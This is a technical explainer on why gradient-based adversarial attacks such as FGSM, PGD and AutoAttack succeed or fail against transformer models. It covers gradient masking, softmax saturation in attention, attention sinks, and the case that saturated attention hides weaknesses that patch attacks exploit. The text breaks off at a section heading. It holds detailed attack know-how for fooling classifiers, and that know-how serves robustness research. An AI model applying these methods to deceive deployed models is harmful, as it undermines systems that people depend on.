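# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks succeed or fail on transformer models

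## What a gradient attack needs, and what gradient masking is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial image as one that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the model assigns to a class other than the true one. A white-box attacker, who can read the model's weights, finds such images using the model's gradients. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes how the loss (a number that measures the error in the output) responds to each weight. It can also compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and the attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

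Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, give puzzling results under such attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under a given attack, for models with no special defence. Robust accuracy was about 0% for every model when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.001, a small vision transformer (ViT) kept 55.4%, while no convolutional network, the older standard design for images, kept more than 30.0%. Other transformers keep some of their accuracy under larger changes. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 38.61% robust accuracy at 4/255, or about 0.016, for a Swin-B, a transformer that applies attention within local windows of the image. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust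 Vision Transformers* (2022) cites another Swin-B that classifies 47.42% of images correctly under attack and 75.05% without one.

The two Swin models resist attacks because they were trained on attacked images. The 55.4% is harder to interpret. Small changes may really fool the vision transformer less often, or adversarial examples may exist that the gradient does not lead to.

### What the attacker may change

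A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the allowed changes as a set $S$ in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For images, the usual set lets every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, each colour value in an 8-bit image can change by up to four of its 255 steps. The 0.001 above is about a quarter of one step, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store.

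A patch attack limits the area the attacker may change. The attacker can repaint a small region as strongly as desired but must leave the rest of the image alone. This corresponds to putting stickers or paint on a road sign, a possibility that *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) raises. On text, the attacker replaces tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. For example, *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests a detector against several attacks, including TextFooler, which swaps words in film reviews. The gradient is a much less direct guide for text than for images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.001, as a pixel can.

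### FGSM and PGD

A linear model shows why tiny changes are enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If each input may change by at most $\varepsilon$, an attacker shifts the score most by moving every input by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. This shift grows with $n$ even though the limit per input stays fixed. A 224 by 224 colour image holds 150,528 numbers, so with weights averaging 0.01 in magnitude and $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the score moves by about 23.6.

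Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough to it, and replaced the loss by its slope at the original input. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits.

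FGSM assumes that the slope at $x$ holds over the whole distance $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss.)

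For example, an input might have two pixels, (0.50, 0.20), with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$. If the gradient there is (0.8, −0.1), its signs are (+1, −1), and the step leads to (0.52, 0.18). Both pixels are still within 0.03 of their starting values, so the projection changes nothing. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the gradient at the new point is (0.5, 0.3), the next step leads to (0.54, 0.20). The first pixel is now 0.04 from its starting value, so the projection reduces it to 0.53.

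The sign function throws away magnitude. Multiply every component of (0.8, −0.1) by 0.001 and the signs are still (+1, −1), so PGD takes exactly the same step. A gradient that is merely small everywhere therefore does not hinder this attack, until it becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, at which point there is no sign left to follow. Even shrinking one pixel's derivative and not the other's changes nothing here. (It would under a limit on total Euclidean distance, where the attacker follows the gradient's actual direction.)

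Problems can arise within a single pixel's derivative, which is a sum over all the routes by which that pixel influences the loss. A transformer has many such routes. A typical ViT cuts the image into 196 patches and turns each into a vector, called a token. A stack of blocks then updates the tokens. Each block has an attention layer, which gives every token a weighted mixture of vectors computed from all the tokens, and a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token separately. A residual connection around each layer adds the layer's input to its output, so a pixel's influence can also bypass the layer. Within attention, changing a pixel alters both the vectors being mixed (the value path) and their weights (the attention-weight path).

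Suppose the right-hand pixel's gradient of −0.1 is the sum of +0.3 along one route and −0.4 along another. If something shrinks the −0.4 by a factor of a thousand, the sum becomes +0.2996. Because the sign has flipped, PGD moves the pixel to 0.22 instead of 0.18. The shrunken value may be an arithmetic error, or it may be the correct slope at that exact point but a poor guide to what happens 0.02 further on. In either case, if the original gradient was the better guide over the length of the step, the attacker gains 0.014 instead of 0.018. In a real image, the damage depends on how many of the 150,528 signs flip and how much those pixels matter.

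### The loss that the attacker climbs

Backpropagation starts at the output, and the gradient can already be gone there. A classifier produces one score per class, its logits $z$, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities $p$ that sum to one. (This softmax is separate from the ones inside the attention layers.) The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient:

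$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model gives the right class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and every coefficient in the formula approaches zero. In floating-point arithmetic, the coefficients can become exactly zero. Croce and Hein ran 100 PGD steps against a published image classifier whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and the attack achieved little. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's predictions, PGD gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of its robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the same failure in networks that read voting marks. After training, these networks often output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and floating-point arithmetic leaves the attacker with zero gradients.

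A margin loss uses the logits directly instead of the probabilities. The CW loss, which Croce and Hein take from Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive when the model errs. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, it equals −2. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes it to −200, while the cross-entropy falls from about 0.14 to a number that 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Because the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the DLR is −0.5 at both scales. Over 43 defended models, their best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR.

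### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, PGD searches for the worst permitted change $\delta$ against the current weights, and the training step then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Adversarial training also makes transformers more robust. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found normally trained models, including those with large-scale pre-training, less robust than adversarially trained ones. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by roughly ten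 percentage points for the transformers in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*.

To test how reliably PGD finds the worst change to an image, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at different places with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients, and Croce and Hein found weaknesses in PGD itself. Its fixed step size is rarely the right one, and it doesn't adjust to whether the loss is still rising.

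AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. When too few steps raise the loss, Auto-PGD halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. One version maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and checks how they affect the model's output. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

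AutoAttack remains a common benchmark. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes a modified attention layer for transformers, reports results under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 of the classifiers it tested from the top 24 of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Any such score is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. For example, the accuracy of the adversarially trained ViT-B in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* is 37.96% after 20 steps of PGD, 37.52% after 100 and 34.62% under AutoAttack.

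### Gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot and colleagues, who used it for defences that build a model without "useful gradients". Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar stored one and so has no gradient for an attack to follow. They argued that such defences hide the directions in which an attack would work but do not remove them. In their own attack, the attacker saw only the target's labels, trained a substitute network on them, attacked the substitute with FGSM and tried the resulting inputs on the target.

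Against a network trained on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, a direct attack of size 0.4 succeeded in 43.29% of cases, and examples from the substitute succeeded in 71.25%. The attacker with less knowledge of the target did better, which makes sense only if the target's own gradient hindered the direct attack. When training used $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the direct attack did better, with 29.56% success against 10.30% for the substitute's examples, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that this network had actually become more robust.

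*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) shows how much the two conditions can differ. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 8/255. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, with input changes of up to 16/255.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
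| On FGSM examples | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 53.5 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 |

The FGSM-trained network does better under FGSM than on clean images, and PGD breaks it completely. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient and found that in masked networks the loss climbs steeply next to the image and then drops, so one long step overshoots the peak. The gradient in this case is large, but it still fits the definition of masking in Goodfellow (2018), *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, which covers any gradient that is too small, too noisy or wrongly directed to be useful, whether or not anyone intended it. Goodfellow's simplest example is a staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The function barely changes what the model computes, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

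Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking built into a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, and sorted the causes of the masking into three kinds.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect because the model contains a step without a usable derivative or because its arithmetic is unstable. One defence recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, and kept 50% accuracy under its inventors' attack at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues left the forward pass unchanged but replaced the recoding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0%. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same problem today in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers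 in few bits. Rounding has zero derivative, but an attacker can compute the attack on a full-precision copy and transfer it to the quantised network.

*Stochastic gradients* arise when the defence randomises the input or the network, so that the gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the gradient from the next. The attacker can overcome this by averaging over many draws. Averaging reduced the accuracy of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images from the originally reported 32.8% to 0.0%. *PDA* (2026) uses random paraphrases to defend models that handle images and text together, and it acknowledges that PGD through a single sample may be the wrong test for this defence.

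*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very deep computation, typically in a defence that repeatedly feeds one network's output into another. PixelDefend, for example, cleans each image with a generative model before classification. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack through the whole pipeline as impractical. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack using an approximate backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

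Nobody designed softmax attention as a defence, so any masking in a transformer would be a side effect. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found this side effect in networks trained with clipped and noisy weight updates, a method for protecting the privacy of the training data. For attention, researchers have proposed two mechanisms. Underflow, the rounding of a tiny positive number to zero, is a numerical error that fits the shattered kind of masking. Saturation, in which softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, resembles the vanishing kind, although a single layer can produce it. More precise arithmetic would fix underflow but not saturation, where the true derivative is itself close to zero.

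## How gradients pass through a softmax attention layer

An attention layer computes three vectors from every token vector $x_i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The model learns the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in training. To update token $i$, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights, and mixes the values according to those weights:

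$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is a scaled dot product, and $d$ is the number of components in a query or key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one for each token $i$. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this design in *Attention Is All You Need*. A layer runs several copies of the computation, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and a further matrix $W_O$ combines their outputs.

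A pixel affects $o_i$ along two paths. Only the attention-weight path runs through softmax, so saturation can block the gradient on that path but not on the other.

### The softmax Jacobian

Take the weights of a single token and drop the index $i$. Raising the score $s_j$ raises the numerator of $a_j$, and it also raises the denominator that all the weights share. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1 - a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_l} = -a_j a_l \quad (l \neq j)$$

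These derivatives form a matrix, the softmax Jacobian, with the compact form $\mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^\top$. For weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.14 & -0.07 \\ -0.14 & 0.16 & -0.02 \\ -0.07 & -0.02 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero, because adding the same amount to all the scores doesn't change the weights. *Escaping the Gradient Vanishing* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2021) shows that the largest possible entry is 0.25, which occurs when one token holds exactly half of the weight. With weights of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, no entry exceeds 0.002, and if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, every entry is zero.

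### The value path and the attention-weight path

By the product rule, a small change in the input changes the output by $\sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j + \sum_j v_j\,da_{ij}$. The Jacobian supplies the change in each weight:

$$da_{ij} = a_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij} - \sum_l a_{il}\,ds_{il}\Big)$$

Putting this into the second sum and using $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ gives

$$do_i = \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j}_{\text{value path}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\,ds_{ij}}_{\text{attention-weight path}}$$

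Along the value path, the attention weights stay fixed and the layer acts as a weighted average. Along the attention-weight path, slightly raising the score of token $j$ moves the output towards $v_j$. The size of this movement depends on the weight token $j$ already has, so a token with almost no weight barely moves the output, even if its value is very different from the current output.

The attention-weight path contributes nothing when the weights are one-hot. The token with all the weight has $v_j = o_i$, and every other token has $a_{ij} = 0$, so each term in the sum is zero. The path also contributes nothing when all the values are equal, because shifting weight between identical vectors doesn't change the output. More generally, the sum is the covariance between the values and the score changes, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is zero whenever all the scores change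 by the same amount, even if the weights are spread out.

### The score gap

With two tokens, the attention weights depend only on the gap between the scores, $g = s_1 - s_2$. The first weight is $a = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the output is the weighted sum of the values, $a v_1 + (1-a)v_2$. In *LASER*, Duvvuri and Dhillon (2024) show that the derivative of the output with respect to the first score is $(v_1 - v_2)\,a(1-a)$.

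The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.0066 at a gap of 5, $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ at 10 and $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ at 20. For a large gap $g$, the factor is close to $e^{-g}$, so it shrinks tenfold each time the gap grows by 2.3.

The derivative is correct at each of these points, but it can give a poor estimate of the effect of a larger change. Suppose $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = -1$ and the gap between the scores is 10. The output is 0.9999. If an attacker could close the gap, the output would fall to 0. Multiplying the derivative by 10 gives a predicted fall of only 0.0009, about 1,100 times too small. Whether this error matters in an attack depends on whether the permitted change to the input can move the scores that far.

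With more tokens, the leading one needs a larger gap to dominate because the others' small weights add up. *SSA*, a 2025 paper on alternatives to softmax, gives a bound for $n$ tokens: if the top score exceeds every other by at least $\delta$, the top weight is at least $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-\delta})$. It treats the resulting collapse onto one token as a basic limitation of softmax. For the 196 patches of a typical ViT, however, a lead of 5 guarantees a weight of only 0.43. If all the other patches trail by exactly 5, $a(1-a)$ for the leading patch is 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25. A lead of 10 raises the guaranteed weight to 0.991. A gap that saturates softmax between two tokens may therefore leave it far from saturated in a full image.

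### What the dot product adds

The attention-weight path also contains the factor $ds_{ij}$, the change in a score when the input changes:

$$ds_{ij} = \frac{dq_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot dk_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A change in the query affects the score more when the key is large, and vice versa. The projection matrices also scale these changes, since $dq_i = W_Q\,dx_i$ and $dk_j = W_K\,dx_j$. Multiplying both matrices by about 3.2 makes every score ten times larger, and every $ds_{ij}$ ten times larger for the same change in the input.

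Larger matrices thus increase $ds_{ij}$, but they also widen the score gaps, which makes $a(1-a)$ smaller. The table shows the net effect for two tokens. The slope is the change in the first attention weight per unit change in the original score gap.

| Original gap | Slope with original scores | Slope with scores ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.066 |
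| 1 | 0.197 | 0.00045 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.00000002 |

The larger scores make the attention weight up to ten times more sensitive near a tie, but over 400 times less sensitive when the original gap is 1. With large query and key matrices, the gradient through the attention weights is therefore almost zero for many inputs and very large for a few.

*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) compares ways of constraining a transformer's matrices. Under one of them, the singular values of the attention matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in different directions) grew explosively during training. The paper proves that when these values are free to grow this way, some inputs bring the softmax Jacobian arbitrarily close to zero. With a stricter constraint on the attention matrices and bounded inputs, the Jacobian always stays above a fixed positive size. The paper suggests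 that large singular values lead to large scores, which saturate the softmax, and that this is a plausible cause of unstable training, though it does not claim to prove that the instability follows.

Transformers normally divide attention scores by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep softmax gradients from becoming too small. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. They suspected that when $d$ is large, the resulting large scores push softmax into regions with extremely small gradients. Their heads used $d = 64$, so an unscaled score has a standard deviation of 8, and the gap between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 11.3. At a gap of 11.3, the gradient factor $a(1-a)$ is about 0.00001. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces that gap to about 1.4, where the factor is about 0.16.

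This argument applies to a network with random weights. Training makes queries and keys depend on each other, since a head works by giving some pairs of tokens much higher scores than others. The divisor is also a constant, so training can cancel it by enlarging $W_Q$ and $W_K$. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention in the Transformer* (2023) notes that dot products can become large for reasons other than the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues plotted the scaled scores inside a small vision transformer and found that they did not follow a normal distribution. Some fell in the range where softmax saturates, and most gradients through softmax were very small even early in training.

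A model can instead limit the scores by scaling queries and keys to unit length before multiplying them. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposes this because, when dot products are unbounded, relatively small differences between them can push the weights of all other tokens close to zero. The paper also points out the opposite danger, that normalised scores can spread attention too evenly. Their dot products lie between −1 and 1, so one token can have at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another, and the top weight among 196 patches is at most 3.7%. To let a head concentrate on one patch, the model has to scale the scores up, and a large enough multiplier makes saturation possible again.

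### Why the slope has no upper limit

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention, which has steep slopes near a tie, is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $K$ times that distance. A small $K$ for a whole network would guarantee that small input changes have small effects.

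Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ be $c\,x_i x_j$ for some constant $c$, and let the values be the tokens themselves. If $x_i = 0$, all of its scores are 0, and it gives each of the $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$. The derivative of its output with respect to $x_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i} = c\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

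The $1/N$ comes from the value path, and the variance comes from the attention-weight path. The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the variance and the slope are both unbounded.

In the same example, the softmax saturates after the token moves a short distance. Take three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, with $c = 1$. The output for the first token is 0, and its slope is 67. Moving the token from 0 to 0.1 shifts its output to about 5.8. When the token reaches 1, the output is 9.999 and the slope has fallen to about 0.009. A weighted average can't leave the range of the values it averages, so a slope of 67 can last only a short way. Kim and colleagues describe the steepness as the speed at which softmax saturates when the token moves. The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slopes anywhere in the input space, so it can be unbounded even if the gradient vanishes at the particular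 input being attacked.

The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, and only for unbounded inputs, so it does not show that transformers are easy to attack. Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but with a constant that depends on the size of the set. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such results, reports that the known bounds grow with sequence length and input size. Pixels have a fixed range, and most transformers normalise the token vectors in each layer, so a real model may well have a finite bound, but it could still be too large to guarantee anything useful. Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that is Lipschitz even on unbounded inputs. It scores tokens by the distance between query and key, and it uses the same matrix to compute both.

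### What remains when every head is saturated

Suppose that in every head of a layer, each token gives all of its weight to one other token. With a single head, and leaving normalisation aside, the layer then computes

$$x_i' = x_i + W_O W_V\, x_{m(i)}$$

where $m(i)$ is the token that receives all the weight from token $i$. The first term is the residual connection. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_i'$, the gradient with respect to the layer's input is

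$$\nabla_{x_j} L = g_j + \sum_{i\,:\,m(i)=j} (W_O W_V)^\top g_i$$

The term $g_j$ arrives through the residual connection at full strength. The sum is the value path, which sends the gradient back along the same links that carried the values forward. The two parts could cancel for some token, but saturation does not cause them to. With several heads, the sum has a term for each head. The same holds in every other layer, so a network whose heads are all saturated can still have a substantial gradient at the pixels.

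An attacker can use this gradient to change the values that patches receive through the head, but not to change which patches those values come from. Suppose patch 1 gives all its attention weight to patch 7. The attacker can compute how to repaint patch 7 so that patch 1 receives a more harmful value, but the gradient through this head contains no information about how to make patch 1 take its value from patch 9 instead.

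*Echo* (2026) derives the exact Jacobian of a head's output with respect to its query, $V^\top(\mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^\top)K/\sqrt{d}$, where the rows of $V$ and $K$ are the values and keys, and proves that saturation suppresses this derivative. An attacker who changes an image changes queries, keys and values together, but the derivation holds keys and values fixed, so it covers only part of the gradient path through the attention weights.

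How much an attack weakens when it loses the gradient through the attention weights therefore depends on how large that gradient would be relative to those through the other paths. This has to be measured in trained models. If the gradients through the value path and the residual connection outweigh the attention-weight gradient at most pixels, losing it changes few of the signs that PGD follows.

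### Vanishing gradients in training

Most research on saturated softmax concerns training, which uses gradients with respect to the network's weights. A layer's query and key matrices affect the loss only through that layer's attention weights, so their gradients, unlike the input gradient, cannot bypass the softmax through the residual connection.

| Gradient with respect to | Routes through the layer | When the attention weights are one-hot |
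|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | attention-weight path | zero |
| $W_V$ | value path | generally nonzero |
| the layer's input | both paths and the residual connection | generally nonzero, without the attention-weight path |

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, show the difference in the opposite situation, where the weights are evenly spread and the values are equal. In a very deep transformer with random initial weights, the token vectors can become nearly identical. Noci and colleagues prove that if they are exactly identical, the gradients with respect to the query and key matrices are zero. In their upper bound on the gradient with respect to the layer's input, one term vanishes for the same reason, but another comes from the value matrix and doesn't depend on the tokens. An upper bound can't show that a gradient survives, but a direct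 calculation can. With uniform weights over $n$ tokens, every output responds to every input token through the matrix $W_V/n$.

*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2024) traced a training failure to small softmax gradients. Each image contained two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. The correct answer was the class of the top-right clothing if the digits matched, and of the bottom-left clothing if they didn't. A small ViT learned to classify clothing, but for hundreds of epochs it chose between the two pictures at random. Some runs had still not learned the rule after 1,000 epochs, while a convolutional network learned it immediately.

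The heads in the stuck models placed their weight on the wrong tokens, leaving the tokens that mattered with too little weight to produce a useful gradient. The heads were not saturated, nor were their weights uniform. A higher learning rate did not help, because other parts of the gradient were already large. Of the changes to the softmax function that Hoffmann and colleagues tried, normalising the scores beforehand worked best. The factor $a_{ij}$ in the attention-weight path accounts for this kind of failure, and the same factor applies when an attacker tries to draw a head towards a token it currently ignores.

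Other researchers have changed the softmax function to enlarge its gradients. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential with periodic functions, which never level off permanently. One version takes the sine of each score before applying the exponential, which limits the ratio between any two weights to $e^2$, the same limit as for normalised queries and keys. This version improved training on their small vision model, but they acknowledge that many unimportant tokens might together outweigh a few important ones.

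Duvvuri and Dhillon averaged the exponentials of the values and took the logarithm. For two tokens with $v_1$ much larger than $v_2$, this changes the factor $a(1-a)$ to roughly $1-a$, so the gradient is strong when the first token has little weight but still vanishes when it has nearly all of it. In language models of up to 7.7 billion parameters, the change raised average accuracy on later tests by up to 1.44%. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each weight by its own score, so the derivative stays nonzero even when one token has all the weight. On a collection of books, with sequences of 1,024 tokens and a common position encoding, this lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 30.53 to 30.29.

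These gains are small, and the new functions also change what the model computes in the forward pass, so larger gradients may not be the only cause. To support their explanation, Duvvuri and Dhillon report that about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20% were below $10^{-7}$ during the training of a 2.2-billion-parameter model. The first figure is weaker evidence of saturation than it looks. They trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a token that spread its attention evenly over all of them would give each a weight just under 0.001. Most weights are also tiny when a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens and almost none to a thousand others, yet $a(1-a)$ is at its maximum for those two.

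The training results are indirectly relevant to attacks. Once a head saturates on most inputs, its query and key matrices receive almost no gradient, so saturated heads may persist in the trained model. An attacker would then usually get little gradient through those heads' attention weights, but gradients can still reach the input through the value path and the residual connection.

### Attention sinks and gradient sinks

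Some heads saturate because this lets them add little to the output. In many language models, a large share of the attention goes to one token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first in the sequence regardless of what that token is. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) traces sinks to the rule that the weights must sum to one. When a head has no useful information to add at some position, it can't give every token a weight of zero, but it can put its weight on a token whose value adds little.

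The paper tests this on a task where a single head has to act only at a trigger token. Across 1,000 test examples, the trained head gave the first token a weight close to 1 at every position except the trigger. A model that replaced softmax with a function that allows all the weights to be zero reached comparable accuracy without developing an attention sink.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) followed the gradient back through such heads in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. The gradient that reaches the value of token $s$ in one head is

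$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_t a_{ts}\, \nabla_{o_t} L$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens that can put weight on $s$. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.9, its value collects 0.9 times the gradient from every one of them. When these gradients all point the same way, the total is 900 times the size of a single one. When they point in unrelated directions, it is about 28 times. Chen and colleagues call a token where the gradient piles up like this a gradient sink.

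They measured the effect in their own language models of 0.1 and 1 billion parameters and in four published ones with 7 to 9 billion, including Llama-3.1-8B. At the input to the attention layers, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. The excess came mainly through the values and less through the keys. Each token in these models can put weight only on itself and on earlier tokens, so the first token always gives itself a weight of 1, and the gradient with respect to its query is exactly zero.

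Little of this excess passes on to earlier layers. Before each attention layer, the models divide every token vector by its size, which also divides the gradient by that size in the backward pass. The first token's vector is extremely large, so its gradient shrinks greatly before rejoining the residual connection. Chen and colleagues propose that models learn these large vectors to limit the gradient. To test this, they weakened the gradient through the values in a 0.3-billion-parameter model. The gradient's typical concentration at the first token fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times, and the large vectors became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. A version that altered only the backward computation also shrank the vectors, which is good evidence that the gradient causes them.

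These gradients are taken with respect to the token vectors, so they resemble an attacker's gradients more than weight gradients do. But Chen and colleagues summed the gradients at each position over a batch of texts before measuring their size. Gradients that differ from text to text partly cancel when summed, so the concentration for a single attacked text could be smaller. Their analysis also relies on the one-directional attention of language models, whereas a typical ViT lets every patch attend to every other.

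When a language model's attention sink is a fixed start marker at the first position, the marker can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same whatever text follows. The gradient that reaches the marker therefore can't flow back to any token the attacker controls. This doesn't mislead the attacker, because changing the later text wouldn't alter the marker's value. To make a head that attends mostly to the marker do something harmful, the attacker would have to shift its attention to another token, and the gradient for that shift passes only through the attention weights, where it is very small.

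## The case that saturated attention weakens standard attacks

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) argues that the weak gradient through the attention weights has made image transformers look more robust than they are. According to the paper, one small patch can capture the attention of almost every other token in a trained transformer. PGD on the cross-entropy loss largely misses this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is nearly zero, so the attack works on the values instead.

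This argument holds only if an attacker can redirect the model's attention and ordinary gradients don't provide the information needed to do so. Lovisotto and colleagues offered separate evidence for each claim, then built Attention-Fool, an attack that targets the attention scores directly.

### How one patch can capture a head

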